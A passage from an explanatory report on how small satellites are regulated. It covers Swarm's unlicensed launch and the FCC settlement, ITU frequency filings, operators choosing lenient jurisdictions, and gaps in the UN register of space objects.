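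That would probably have been enough to stop Swarm, but the FAA's power is over whoever launches the rocket. American law requires an FAA licence for launches from American territory and for launches by American companies anywhere. An Indian organisation launching from India doesn't need one, even if the satellites are American. ThePrint's article stated that the FAA must authorise the launch of anything American, which is too broad. Rocket Lab is an American company, so its flights from New Zealand need FAA licences. Swarm's second set of satellites would therefore have gone through a payload review that the SpaceBEEs avoided.

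The FCC could refuse a licence but could not stop a launch, and it had no routine way of telling the launch company about a refusal. Its power over collision risk also depends on the satellite using radio. The Aerospace Corporation (2018), an American non-profit that advises the government on space, pointed out that a satellite with no transmitter or receiver would need no FCC licence. Under the commercial rules of the time, no agency would have reviewed its compliance with debris rules. The corporation's examples were art projects and satellites used to calibrate telescopes. Few operators would want a satellite without radio, but some who do will be newcomers with small budgets.

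### The settlement

The FCC closed the case in December 2018 with its order *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018, FCC 18-184). Swarm admitted launching and operating the satellites without permission. According to the lawyers Flick, Cohen and Kessler in *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2019), it also admitted testing its equipment without authorisation before the launch, sometimes with weather balloons and cars driving around Palo Alto. Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and to follow a compliance plan for five years.

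For the first three years, Swarm also had to notify the FCC before every launch. According to *FCC fines company $900K for unapproved satellite launch*, a post on the space blog Behind the Black, Swarm had to report when it bought a place on a rocket, shipped the satellites, and had them installed, and when a launch was approaching. The reports had to name the rocket, the time and place of launch, and a person to contact.

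This was probably the most useful part of the settlement, because it gave the FCC the information it had lacked in January, early enough to act on it. The duty applied only to Swarm, however, so another company could still have ignored a refusal without the FCC hearing about its launch plans.

The penalty was larger than the one FCC staff had first negotiated. *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* disclosed that O'Rielly's colleagues had rejected the first agreement and that staff had reopened talks with Swarm, but it did not give the original figure. FCC Chairman Ajit Pai wrote in a separate statement that the commissioners' feedback had produced a better outcome.

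### What the FCC and the brokers changed

In April 2018, before it settled with Swarm, the FCC published an enforcement advisory, which reminds companies of existing rules without adding new ones. The advisory warned that launch companies might have to remove an unlicensed satellite from the rocket, which could disrupt the launch and affect the other satellites on board (Henry, 2018, *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch*). It also told launch companies to be careful if a customer sought a licence from another country late in the preparations.

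The warning gave brokers a commercial reason to check that satellites were licensed. A broker that has to remove a satellite from a shared rocket at the last moment may inconvenience many paying customers. Spaceflight announced that it would not put an unlicensed satellite on a rocket and would probably not load one into a dispenser, according to GeekWire. Rocket Lab's chief executive, Peter Beck, said the company would not launch anything without the relevant approvals. Antrix asked American customers to check with the FCC before shipping satellites to India.

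These were promises by launch companies, which the FCC does not license. Spaceflight and Rocket Lab promised to turn away customers without approval, while Antrix only asked customers to check their own approvals, which would not have stopped a company that knew it had none. The Space Review's article suggested that launch companies agree on a common way to verify customers' documents and make it easier to move to a later flight, so that operators would be less tempted to cut corners to keep a launch date.

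Both ideas would also help people who make honest mistakes. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, which promotes the sustainable use of space, told Henry that university cubesat builders were sometimes unaware that they needed a licence. A broker who asks to see the licence several months before launch reminds them to get one, but with a company like Swarm, the broker needs to check the company's answer with the regulator.

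### A satellite that lost its place

In August 2022 a launch check did keep a satellite on the ground. GTOSat, a 6U cubesat built by NASA to study the Earth's outer radiation belt, had a place on an Atlas V rocket carrying a missile-warning satellite for the US Space Force. GTOSat was bound for a geostationary transfer orbit, a long ellipse from low altitude out to about 36,000 km. American rules at the time required satellites to leave orbit within 25 years of the end of their missions.

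How long a satellite stays up in such an elliptical orbit depends heavily on its launch date. The GTOSat team had been struggling to keep the satellite's time in orbit within 25 years. A final delay to the main satellite "pushed us above the limit", John Lucas of NASA told a conference, SpaceNews reported. The team asked for a waiver and hurriedly added a reflector to make the cubesat easier to track, but did not get the waiver. The rocket left on 4 August without GTOSat or a second small satellite with the same problem. GTOSat went into storage while NASA looked for another launch.

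This time the Space Force was flying its own mission, so the check did not depend on a broker's assumptions. Its officials knew before launch that the two satellites did not comply. They were willing to leave them behind, even though one belonged to another government agency and had become non-compliant partly because of a delay that agency could not control. A commercial broker would have found this harder, since it loses revenue when it leaves a customer behind.

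GTOSat is weaker evidence about whether a launch check would stop an operator like Swarm. Its team had done its own calculations and asked openly for an exception, so the Space Force did not have to uncover anything. The team also worked for NASA, which could not quietly take its satellite to a foreign rocket. The case shows that a launch check can enforce a rule strictly when the organisation running the flight supports the rule and has accurate information. Spaceflight had no firm policy and, by its own account, lacked accurate information.

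### Routine enforcement

Most FCC action against small operators is very different from the Swarm case. In 2024, for example, the agency settled with R2 Space, a Michigan company with a licence for one satellite. R2 Space had changed its legal form on 19 March 2021, and six days later Meta Aerospace bought 61.75% of it. Both steps changed who held the licence, so R2 Space needed the FCC's approval first, but it had not asked for it.

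R2 Space itself reported the sale, 29 days late, by applying for approval after the fact. It reported the change of legal form more than a year later. FCC licensing staff referred the matter to the enforcement bureau in August 2021, but the bureau did not send its formal questions until July 2023. The company conceded the violation a month later and agreed in February 2024 to pay $8,000 (FCC, *In the Matter of R2 Space, LLC*, 2024).

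The paperwork and the delay probably hurt R2 Space more than the money. The company had to appoint a senior manager as compliance officer, write operating procedures and a manual, train staff every year and file four reports over three years. The investigation was also holding up the sale of its licence to ICEYE, a Finnish satellite company. But the FCC suspended the compliance duties for any period in which R2 Space held no licence, which may have spared the company most of them once the sale went through.

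It is encouraging that the FCC dealt with a minor violation by a very small licensee, but less so that it took almost three years to resolve something the company had reported itself and did not dispute. If part 100 leads more applicants to certify things that turn out to be wrong, the enforcement bureau will have more cases like this one, and start-ups may wait years for an answer while investors or buyers hesitate.

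### Did the penalty deter anyone?

O'Rielly doubted that the $900,000 penalty would deter anyone but thought bad publicity would. The sum was not trivial for a new company, at nearly twice the full fee for a part 25 licence. The FCC treated defying a refusal as worse than operating a licensed satellite badly, and its other satellite settlements of the period were far smaller. L3Harris, a large defence contractor, paid $100,000 in 2019 after a small experimental satellite sent 324 transmissions outside its permitted frequencies. DISH, a television company, paid $150,000 in 2023 for leaving an old satellite in the wrong orbit.

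Investors might still accept a $900,000 penalty to reach orbit ahead of a competitor. A week after the FCC froze Swarm's second licence, another US agency, the National Science Foundation, awarded the company $740,000 for its research, according to Quartz. That was more than four-fifths of the eventual penalty.

The freeze was probably a heavier burden. Swarm missed its April 2018 flight with Rocket Lab while the FCC deliberated. In June it told the agency that it "urgently needs to demonstrate the viability" of its network to partners, investors and customers. Its next three satellites, all licensed, flew in December on a Falcon 9 rideshare that Spaceflight organised, about eight months later than planned. The company recovered well. In 2019 the FCC authorised it to operate 150 satellites, and SpaceX bought it in 2021.

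Publicity affected Swarm. Spangelo called the coverage "difficult to watch", and other space companies criticised Swarm in public because they feared stricter rules for everyone. "Any time someone breaks the rules, we're going to get more rules," said Katherine Monson of the ground-station company KSAT. Such pressure works on companies that need investors and business partners. It would matter less to a student team whose members will soon graduate, or to an operator nobody has heard of.

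The FCC's April 2024 presentation, *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*, lists recent cases including Swarm, L3Harris and DISH, but no other launch comparable to Swarm's. The list is incomplete, since it omits R2 Space, which had settled only two months earlier. The lack of a later case is also weak evidence that the penalty worked, because nobody could remember a case before Swarm either, even though the only safeguard then was a broker's trust in its customers.

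The biggest change for a company tempted to repeat Swarm's decision is that it is now less likely to get on a rocket. Most small satellites now fly with American launch companies, whose flights go through the FAA's payload review, although the share may be lower for universities and start-ups than for Starlink. When an operator uses a foreign launch company, the check still depends on that company or its broker asking to see the licence.

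The FCC's greatest power over Swarm came from the company's need for future licences. A business that plans a hundred satellites must keep applying for them, and the agency could have declared Swarm unfit to hold any. Once Swarm had settled, the FCC did not pursue that question, absent new evidence. The threat would have had little effect on an operator that wanted to fly one cubesat and never apply again. For that operator, a refusal would have been effective only before the satellite was loaded into the dispenser.

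## Do international frequency rules reach small operators, and can operators pick an easier country?

The FCC had leverage over Swarm because the company needed more American licences. No international body has similar leverage over satellite operators. The ITU, which keeps the master register of radio frequencies, deals only with governments, so its rules reach a cubesat team only if the team's government applies them. A team might therefore be tempted to look for a government that requires less.

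### From a cubesat team to the master register

The ITU's Radio Regulations are a treaty setting out which frequencies each kind of radio service may use. Governments revise it at a conference every three or four years. Chuen Chern Loo, who heads the ITU division that publishes and registers satellite filings, explained in *ITU Regulatory procedures for small satellite filings* that the treaty bars any private person or company from operating a transmitter without a government licence. It also requires the government to tell the ITU about the satellite.

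Some frequencies require coordination, a lengthy negotiation with other governments, before anyone may use them. Small satellites usually avoid those frequencies. Suppose a university team builds a cubesat that will send readings to a single ground station on frequencies exempt from coordination.

The team's government starts by sending the ITU an advance notice that names the satellite and its operator and describes the planned orbit, frequencies, transmitting power, antennas and ground stations. The team supplies these details, but only the government can submit them. According to ITU's *Regulatory Procedure for Non-GSO satellite networks identified as short-duration mission*, a set of slides on the current rules, the notice costs 570 Swiss francs. If nobody pays, the ITU cancels the filing but still expects the money. It also returns notices that lack required information, according to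 ITU (2022) training slides.

The ITU usually posts the notice online within a week and formally publishes it within two months. Other governments then have four months to comment. If one of them expects interference, the cubesat's government must first look for a solution that requires no change from anyone else. It may ask the other government to adjust only if it finds no such solution, which gives existing users the stronger position. The two governments do not have to tell the ITU how they settled the matter.

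Finally, the government sends a notification with the frequencies the satellite will use, which must fall within the range in the advance notice. The ITU checks them against its table of permitted uses and its power limits. If they comply, it enters them in the master register, and other governments must take them into account when they assign their own frequencies.

For a satellite exempt from coordination, an entry in the ITU's register shows only that the satellite uses a permitted frequency at a permitted power. The ITU does not examine how likely the satellite is to cause harmful interference, according to its *Handbook on Small Satellites* (2023). The ITU leaves that judgment to the governments that read the advance notice and comment on it.

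### Volunteers and amateur frequencies

Student teams that use amateur-radio frequencies also deal with the International Amateur Radio Union (IARU), a federation of national amateur-radio societies. Its volunteers help teams choose frequencies that will not clash with those of other amateur satellites. The government must still file with the ITU, and Loo told teams to have the advance notice sent there before they approached the IARU.

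A team has to tell the ITU its frequencies before the volunteers have agreed to them. Loo therefore advised against naming a very narrow range in the advance notice. If the final choice falls outside the range in the notice, the government has to send a new or modified one, according to an ITU help page for small satellites.

Governments can also file for too wide a frequency range. Satellites often receive commands and send back data on two ranges near 2 GHz, each 85 or 90 MHz wide. A small satellite typically needs only a few megahertz, but Loo reported that many governments were filing for the whole range. Other governments could not use such vague notices to rule out interference, so they had to send comments and begin discussions that precise notices would have made unnecessary.

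The ITU charges nothing for amateur filings, but the operators must have no financial interest, as under part 97. Amateur satellites also have only secondary status in one amateur range, 435 to 438 MHz, so they must not interfere with the main users there and cannot claim protection from interference by them.

Before the 2019 conference, ITU's *Satellite issues* noted that short missions were beginning to operate outside the amateur service. The IARU's volunteers can do little for the operators of those missions, so a start-up that sells data has to rely on its government and its own knowledge of the rules.

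### Why filings came late or not at all

Until the end of 2020, the ITU took up to three months to publish an advance notice and did not accept the notification until six months after that, so the whole procedure took at least nine months. Loo gave the range as nine months to seven years, but the seven years are a deadline for starting to use the frequencies, counted from the advance notice. A company financing and building a large system may need most of that time, whereas cubesat teams had difficulty with the nine-month minimum.

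Nine months is a large part of a cubesat's life. In a draft of its handbook, ITU (2021) said that satellites of 1 to 10 kg typically take one to three years to build and that their missions typically last just as long. Some missions last only weeks. The advance notice also has to describe the orbit, which a rideshare customer may not know until it has booked a flight. A team that waited for this information could easily have less than nine months left.

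Governments at an ITU assembly in 2015 offered another explanation, that some developers of small satellites might not know the ITU's procedures (Resolution ITU-R 68; ITU, 2015). Not knowing them could delay notifications and sometimes lead to launches that bypassed the procedures altogether. The assembly asked governments to inform builders of the rules and encourage them to start filing as early as possible, and it called for better guidance.

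Four years later, governments acknowledged in ITU's *Resolution 32 (WRC-19)* (2019) that some short missions had operated from beginning to end without appearing in the register. Neither resolution gave a figure for missing or late filings, so the size of the problem is unknown. The register could not supply one, because it contains only what governments send. Comparing it with a list of satellites in orbit would help, but the match would be imperfect because one filing can cover a whole fleet and, as the FCC noted, a single operator often has several filings.

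Ignorance of the rules is a plausible cause, but governments caused some of the delays. The FCC has generally sent the ITU filing for an experimental satellite only after granting the licence, and Leaf Space, a ground station company, told the agency that experimental operators had historically received their licences close to launch. A team that knew every rule could still have missed the ITU's minimum notice period because the FCC had not yet sent the filing.

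In July 2026 the FCC decided to send these filings while the application is still pending, which should help a well-informed team more than guidance would. If the satellite would share frequencies with federal agencies, the applicant must first obtain a letter of no objection from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which manages the federal government's frequencies.

The ITU says the 2015 resolution led to the *Handbook on Small Satellites*, but the first edition did not appear until July 2023. On a 2024 Kratos podcast, *Small Satellites, Regulatory Implications and a View to the Future*, ITU official Ellie Xiuqi Wang said that the industry had often moved on by the time the ITU finished a document. The ITU now adds new material to a web page instead of waiting for another edition.

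### What changed after 2019

The 2019 conference shortened the procedure for every satellite exempt from coordination. Since January 2021 the ITU has had two months to publish the advance notice, and it accepts the notification four months after publication, so the procedure now takes at least six months. Loo told Kratos that the conference made the change because the industry found the old procedure too slow for small projects.

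Resolution 32 also created an optional route for short missions. To use it, a government must show that the system meets several conditions:

- it has no more than ten satellites, which should not normally weigh more than 100 kg each;
- it operates for no more than three years, with no extension;
- its frequencies are exempt from coordination;
- its operator can stop the transmissions immediately if they cause harmful interference.

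The government may describe the orbit as planned early in the project, which helps teams that have not yet booked a launch. It sends the notification within two months after the first satellite launches. It must also promise to act if the satellite causes unacceptable interference. The ITU then has up to four months to publish its findings.

This route saves less time than it appears to, because the six-month minimum still applies. The minimum also created a conflict for teams that launched soon after their advance notice. They had to notify the ITU within two months of launch, but the general rules did not allow the ITU to accept a notification so early. The board that interprets the rules settled this by keeping the later date as the official one and noting when the notification actually arrived.

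The main benefit of registering as a short mission is access to two extra frequency ranges, near 137 and 148 MHz, for controlling the satellite. Short missions can use these ranges without the coordination that most other satellites need, but they must keep within power limits and cannot claim protection from interference by existing users. The operator also cannot extend its registration, change the recorded details or suspend them for a time. An operator that does not need the extra frequencies has little reason to accept these limits.

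Registration may still come too late for the shortest missions. A government can wait two months after launch to notify the ITU, and the ITU can take four more to publish its findings. A satellite that stays in orbit for only five months could be gone before its frequencies appear in the register, even if everyone meets every deadline. Other governments would still have known about it from the advance notice.

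The three-year limit also doesn't match the American licence of the same period. Both sets of rules allowed ten satellites, but the FCC let them stay in orbit for up to six years. The soil-sensor cubesat described earlier, due to fall from orbit after four years, would have needed the ITU's ordinary procedure unless its owner planned to switch it off a year early.

It is unclear how many operators have used the short-mission route, so it is hard to call it a success. The ITU publishes the notices online, but its guidance page gives no total. Resolution 32 required the head of the ITU's radio bureau to report on the route to the 2023 conference. In 2024 Loo cited the route as evidence that the rules were keeping up with the industry, but did not say how many governments had used it.

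### What the ITU can do when a government does not file

The ITU's main sanction is to withhold recognition, as it cannot fine a government or an operator. International rights to a frequency come from the master register. If a satellite is missing from it, other governments do not have to plan around that satellite, and its operator has a weak case if another satellite interferes with its signal.

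Losing protection from interference matters a great deal to a company that hopes to run a network for decades, but little to the operator of a cubesat that will burn up next year. The ITU's sanction is therefore weakest against the operators most likely to be missing from the register.

Loo told Kratos that the ITU learns of harmful interference only when a government makes an official complaint. It can then bring the governments involved together, and it has agreements with countries including Brazil, Germany and Korea to use their monitoring stations to find the source. The ITU may cancel a satellite's entry in its register if the satellite was entered without completing the coordination it needed and keeps causing interference, but this doesn't affect operators who never had an entry.

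According to Loo, 99.94% of registered spectrum was free of reported harmful interference in 2023. This is some reassurance that the system works for those who use it, but it is weak evidence about satellites whose frequencies were never filed. The figure covers registered spectrum of every kind and includes only official complaints. A university that loses a few minutes of data to an unknown cubesat may never persuade its government to complain.

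In practice, national governments enforce the ITU's rules. The FCC submits its licensees' filings to the ITU, so a launch company that asks to see an American licence also helps enforce those rules, without having to understand the ITU's procedures. Enforcement is weakest where a government has no working system for licensing satellites, or does not know that a local university has built a satellite.

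### Can an operator choose its government?

International law leaves room for jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing the country whose rules are easiest to satisfy. The Radio Regulations require a licence from the government to which a station "is subject", and the Outer Space Treaty refers to "the appropriate State". Neither phrase clearly identifies one country when a company is spread across several.

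American law also lets operators seek licences in other countries, as the FCC stated in its July 2026 order. TechFreedom, a think tank, wanted to bar any company incorporated in the United States from serving American customers under a foreign licence. The FCC refused because it had seen no evidence that such a ban was necessary and feared that companies would restructure to escape it. The agency expected most American companies to choose an American licence because its new rules would be more predictable, but it gave no figures on how many had gone abroad.

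There is little evidence that small operators choose a country for its easier licensing. The FCC's 2018 warning to launch companies about customers who seek a foreign licence late in the preparations suggests that officials took the risk seriously, but it does not show how often this happened. Swarm's Indian launch is not an example, since the company had sought its licence at home.

There is better evidence that national rules differ enough to make shopping for an easier country worthwhile. *Small Satellites, Heavy Burdens* (Von Hollen, 2025), a prize essay published by the Canadian Bar Association, compared Canada's rules for cubesats with American ones. Canada required operators to submit a debris plan and to bring satellites down within 25 years of the end of the mission. It set no other measurable standards for the plan. The American limit was five years, so a cubesat that would take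 ten years to fall after its mission could meet Canada's rules but would need a waiver in the United States.

Canada's government proposed in December 2024 to reverse this difference. Its plan would adopt the five-year limit and add two requirements that the FCC did not impose on small satellites. A single satellite would need at least a 90% chance of successful disposal, and each satellite in a group of two or more would need 99%. Every satellite at or above 400 km would also need engines to avoid collisions, with a backup.

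The soil-sensor cubesat, with no engine and an orbit at 500 km, would satisfy Canada's existing rule but fail the proposed one. Few small satellites have propulsion, so many Canadian teams would face the same problem. They could fly lower if they found a suitable launch, or they could look for a licence in another country.

Von Hollen wanted Canada to exempt cubesats that would fall out of orbit naturally within about five years, and to publish example designs that small teams could copy. The essay favours cubesat builders, and Canada had not adopted the proposal when the essay appeared in October 2025. But the warning about uneven national rules is sound. If a strict country drives its operators abroad, it can no longer supervise them, even though their satellites still cross the same orbits.

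Von Hollen's essay held up the FCC's separate process for small satellites as a model, but the agency voted to abolish it nine months later. An operator comparing countries has to consider how long the rules are likely to stay the same, as well as what they require today.

Fees also differ between countries. The FCC charged $30,000 under its streamlined process, compared with the ITU's 570 francs, so a small company could save much more by choosing a cheaper national regulator than by avoiding the ITU.

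### Filing first and applying later

Competition between countries has already changed American practice on ITU filings. Many governments send a filing before the operator has applied for a satellite licence. In 2016 the FCC stopped forwarding advance notices for operators that had not yet applied, so an American start-up could begin the ITU's minimum wait later than its foreign competitors. In the part 100 order, the FCC said it would again accept filings without a satellite application, to give operators licensed in the United States the same flexibility as those licensed elsewhere.

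A start-up that wants to use this option must first submit the FCC's main form, and it pays the ITU's fees. It can have up to five of these ITU filings. It must apply for a satellite licence within two years of the ITU receiving a filing, or the FCC will move to withdraw that filing. The filing does not give the company any right to use the frequencies.

This helps a small team because the six-month wait can run while it finishes its design or raises money. But companies may also file for satellites they never intend to build. Lockheed Martin, a large defence and space contractor, warned the FCC about such speculative filings, and the agency responded with the limit of five and cut its proposed deadline from four years to two. The limit and the shorter deadline will probably discourage speculation more than the fee, which is too small to deter anyone with investors.

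The FCC openly sought to attract operators, saying the United States should be "the best place for the space industry to build, operate, and license". Such competition can lead governments to abandon useful rules, but here it mostly removed a delay. In the same order, the FCC kept its numerical limits on the risk of collision and of injury on the ground.

### Access to a large market

An operator with a foreign licence still needs the FCC's permission, known as market access, to communicate with ground stations in the United States. The agency considers competition, the available frequencies and compliance with its rules. This requirement is the main check on jurisdiction shopping, because an operator that chooses a lenient country still has to satisfy the FCC if it wants American customers.

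The FCC favours satellites licensed in some countries over others. If a World Trade Organization (WTO) member licensed the satellite and the WTO's telecommunications agreement covers its service, the FCC presumes that letting it into the American market will promote competition. Opponents can challenge this presumption. In other cases, the company must show that American satellites have a fair chance to compete in the relevant foreign markets.

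Under part 100, a company must seek market access for the satellite itself. Previously, it could gain access through the licence of an American ground station, so the FCC might review the same satellite several times. Several companies wanted an exemption for satellites that use American ground stations only to receive commands or send down images. The FCC refused because these signals can also cause interference. It will still grant temporary permission, such as for the first days after launch, and it is considering a simpler process for companies that rent out ground stations.

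Even with these conditions, foreign and American licences differ when control of a company changes. An American licensee needs the FCC's approval beforehand, a rule that R2 Space broke. A foreign-licensed operator with market access generally only has to notify the agency afterwards, which may be an advantage for a start-up that expects to take on new investors.

Market access also affects operators who aren't looking for a country with easier rules. A satellite in low orbit is within reach of any one ground station for only a few minutes at a time, so a company that sells fresh images may need stations in several countries, each of which can set its own conditions. AnySignal, which was arguing for better treatment abroad, told the FCC that an American operator building a ground station in Canada needs several approvals in succession, each with its own waiting period. A large company with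 a regulatory department can handle such delays more easily than a start-up.

The FCC has no leverage over operators who need nothing from the United States. A university that receives its data through an antenna on its own roof, for example, does not need access to any foreign market. If its government does not ask about frequencies, whoever loads the cubesat onto the rocket is probably the last person who might.

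## Does the UN register show who operates which satellite?

After a launch, a government's one remaining routine duty is to enter the satellite in its national register and report it to the United Nations. Most governments eventually do, so the UN register covers the great majority of satellites ever launched. But an entry only has to link a satellite to a country. It usually doesn't show which company or university operates the satellite, or which object it is when one rocket releases a hundred.

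### What governments must report

In 1961 the UN General Assembly called on states to report their launches. McDowell explains this as an attempt to calm fears that a superpower would put weapons in orbit. The Registration Convention of 1975 made reporting a duty for the states that join it. It had 77 member states in September 2023, compared with 112 for the Outer Space Treaty, according to Chernykh (2023) in *Some Considerations on How to Improve the UN Register*. Other states can still report voluntarily under the 1961 resolution, as Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand have done.

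The duty falls on the "launching State", which means any of the states that could be liable for damage by the satellite, including one that "procures" the launch. The state must send the UN five kinds of information:

- the name of the launching state or states;
- a designator or registration number for the object;
- the date and place of launch;
- the basic orbit, meaning the time taken to circle the Earth, the tilt relative to the equator, and the highest and lowest points;
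- the object's general function.

It should also tell the UN when the object is no longer in orbit.

This list does not include the owner or operator. UNOOSA's standard form has room for both, but governments may leave them blank. The entry for the soil-sensor cubesat could therefore state that the United States launched it from California on a certain date for technical purposes, without naming the start-up. Entries can also go out of date, because no rule requires governments to report that a working satellite has passed from one country to another.

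The Convention sets no deadline either. Some governments wanted notice before or at launch, but the negotiators settled on "as soon as practicable". UNOOSA interviewed officials for its study *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023) and found that governments took this to mean anything from days to years.

UNOOSA records what governments send and has no power to question it. The clearest examples are military satellites. *Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018) reports that the United States described a photographic reconnaissance satellite launched in 2013 as a craft for practical uses "such as weather or communications". A student team has no such reason to hide its satellite's purpose, but nobody at the UN would notice if the team's government registered the satellite incorrectly.

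### When several states could register

If a Peruvian university pays a German integrator to put its cubesat on a SpaceX rocket in California, the United States is a launching state because the rocket left from its territory. Peru probably is too, because its university bought the launch, and Germany might be. The Convention requires launching states to decide together which of them will register the satellite. It has no default if they never discuss it and no procedure for settling a disagreement, so each government can assume that another will register the satellite.

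By custom, the owner's country registers a satellite, but this fails when ownership is unclear or that country declines. In 2002, separate French-launched rockets carried two communications satellites, NSS-6 and NSS-7, for the Dutch company New Skies. The Netherlands accepted responsibility for operating them but denied that it had to register them, because the company took delivery only once they were in orbit. France did not register them either, although it registers its own satellites and rockets thoroughly. Protostar 1, launched from French territory in 2008, belonged to the American subsidiary of a Bermudan company, and none of the three governments registered it. These were large satellites, and all parties to the contracts had lawyers. A university sending its first cubesat through a foreign integrator is less likely to have anyone who knows to ask which country should register it.

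Officials told the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) that they usually decide which country should register a satellite by looking at who licensed it, who owns it and who controls it. Several described the right country as the one with its "hands on the joystick". Countries with launch sites have occasionally registered a foreign satellite unwillingly, as a last resort, to avoid leaving an "orphan satellite" with no registering state. The treaty's wording also causes trouble. Spanish-speaking officials noted that their version replaces "procures" with a word meaning "promotes".

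Some governments, and even some launch companies, now want to settle which state will register a foreign customer's satellite before they agree to launch it. This is probably the best time to ask, because the operator has a strong reason to press its own ministry for an answer while it still needs a place on the rocket, and almost no reason after launch.

### How complete the register is

Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell listed every payload known to have reached space, using the American tracking catalogue, published information and astronomers' observations, and compared the list with the documents that governments had sent to the UN. Governments had registered 94.6% of the 7,113 payloads launched by the end of 2014. By the end of 2016, they had registered 7,106 of 7,575, or 93.8%. An unnamed government official was therefore wrong about satellites as a whole in telling SpaceNews in March 2015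 that ignoring the register was normal and "no one does it".

That left 469 payloads. Sixty of them had flown in 2016, and their registrations may simply have been late. *Unregistered Satellites*, the summary table published with McDowell's *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, gives a probable reason why each of the 469 was unregistered.

| Probable reason | Payloads | Examples |
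|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 140 | 31 Chinese small satellites; 21 American payloads from September and December 2013 |
| State thought the object was outside the rules | 87 | Instrument packages; payloads waiting aboard the International Space Station |
| Confusion or dispute over who was responsible | 76 | 42 satellites of the international organisations Intelsat and Inmarsat |
| State was not yet taking part | 66 | Vietnam, Switzerland, Estonia |
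| State had sent no recent reports | 63 | China (21), Israel (15) |
| Probably deliberate | 20 | Soviet weapons tests; secret American satellites |
| Occasional gaps with no known reason | 17 | Italy (7) |

The researchers inferred these reasons, since governments rarely explain an omission. Only about 4% of the gaps looked deliberate, and all of those involved government spacecraft. The accidental omissions included Iridium 33, the American satellite that struck a dead Russian satellite in 2009.

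The table has no separate row for cubesats, so their exact share is unknown. Besides the 31 Chinese small satellites, it includes four cubesats from the weather-data company Spire and more than a dozen others, such as Peru's UAPSat and Uruguay's AntelSat. Small satellites therefore made up at least a tenth of the gaps, and probably more, because some of the other rows must contain unnamed cubesats. This estimate is too rough to show whether governments forget to register cubesats more often than larger satellites. The Chinese figure suggests that they may, since it was only six when the count stopped at the end of 2014.

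Jakhu and colleagues expected small satellites to be a growing problem for the UN register for two reasons. Some governments have no procedure for collecting the details needed for registration, so a university's satellite may be missing from the national register too. Many small satellites also stay in orbit only briefly. Governments usually registered satellites within one to two years of launch, and about 140 registrations came ten or more years late, so a cubesat released from the International Space Station can burn up before its entry appears.

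The entries that governments do submit are mostly accurate. Governments had supplied the required orbital figures for 92% of the registered satellites the researchers checked, and these usually agreed with American tracking data. The mistakes were careless ones, such as figures that appeared to be in nautical miles instead of kilometres and at least one case where someone had forgotten to subtract the radius of the Earth.

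### Has the register kept up?

McDowell's breakdown stops at 2016, before Starlink and regular rideshares, but UNOOSA has given overall figures since then. At the end of 2022 it had received registrations for 85% of nearly 14,000 satellites, according to SpaceWatch.Global (2022). In November 2023 it reported that 15,550 of almost 17,000 were registered, or about 92%. The number registered had grown by more than the 2,250 registrations it had received that year, so the two percentages probably rest on different counts. By early 2026 the share was again about 85%, according to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*. If that share applies to the roughly 25,000 payloads that Jonathan's Space Pages lists up to the end of 2025, about 3,700 were missing from the register, compared with 469 nine years earlier.

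Much of this gap is probably due to delay. UNOOSA registered a record 2,636 objects in 2025 (UNOOSA, 2026), but that year's launches carried 4,526 payloads, 3,720 of them American. One late batch of US submissions can therefore change the worldwide share of registered objects by several percentage points. UNOOSA also takes time to process submissions. In February 2026 it was working through 24, including two from the United States and others from countries that were submitting for the first time or do so only occasionally, such as Croatia, Bulgaria and Morocco.

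ESA saw two encouraging trends in its May 2026 survey: governments are registering old objects retroactively, and the time between launch and registration is getting shorter. The first is solid progress, but the second needs some caution because the delay can be measured only for satellites that have been registered. Registration will therefore look faster for recent launch years than it turns out to be.

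Compliance up to 2016 was good for a treaty without inspections or penalties. Governments had little to gain by leaving ordinary satellites out, and there were few enough launches for officials to keep up. More governments now register satellites. Morocco and Monaco had never done so when McDowell compiled the 2016 list, but both had by UNOOSA's 2023 study. The register has become less up to date, but penalties would do little to fix the shortage of clerical staff behind the delays.

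### Which object is which?

Even with a complete register, a satellite operator could not identify an approaching object from the register alone. In registering a satellite, a government states that it exists, but a different group of people must match it to a particular object on the radar. In the United States, the State Department keeps the official register, while the military's 18th Space Defense Squadron keeps the tracking catalogue and adds objects without waiting for anyone to register them.

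A satellite launched alone is straightforward to track. After a rideshare launch, radars detect a cluster of perhaps a hundred objects, many of them nearly the same size, drifting slowly apart. Trackers can follow and number each object, but to work out which one is the university's cubesat, they need the order in which the rocket released its satellites, position data from the operators, or radio signals from the satellites.

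ESA has followed every rideshare since 2018, which it defines as a launch with at least ten payloads and at least three kinds of mission. For each one, it records how many months trackers took to identify 10%, 50% and 90% of the payloads. It stops counting after a year and notes that some payloads may never be identified. It also records how many of the payloads belonged to constellations, since a company with thirty satellites on board can help trackers identify all of them at once. If the satellites belong to thirty universities instead, someone has to find each team and persuade it to help, and some teams will have lost contact with their satellite on the first day.

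An unidentified satellite makes collisions harder to avoid. Suppose tracking data show that object 61 from last month's rideshare will pass within a hundred metres of a working Earth-observation satellite. If object 61 has been identified, the larger satellite's operator can ask its owner whether it has propulsion and whether the owner has more accurate position data. If both satellites can steer, the operators can agree which will move. If object 61 is unidentified, the larger satellite's operator has nobody to ask and must guess, and may burn fuel to avoid a satellite that was about to move anyway. The cubesat's owner is also worse off, because a team that does not know object 61 is theirs cannot act on a warning about it.

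The UN register is of little use to satellite trackers. Its orbital figures describe the size and tilt of an orbit but not where on that orbit the satellite is, and governments do not update them regularly. *The need to improve registration practices* (Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that this makes them too coarse for managing traffic. Registration can itself depend on tracking. A 2022 UN paper, which Chernykh summarises, attributed some late registrations to the difficulty of matching tracked objects with particular satellites after a shared launch. The delay was usually only days or weeks, but this dependence means that the register cannot help trackers with the satellites they find hardest to identify.

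### Volunteers and commercial trackers

Radio amateurs fill part of the gap. A satellite's signal shifts in frequency as it approaches and then recedes from a ground station, in a pattern that depends on its orbit. A listener who recognises a cubesat's signal can compare its shift with the pattern each candidate object's orbit would produce and see which fits. SatNOGS, a volunteer project with a public satellite database, gives every satellite its own identifier and lists the tracking catalogue's number beside it, so volunteers can collect signals from a satellite before anyone knows its catalogue number.

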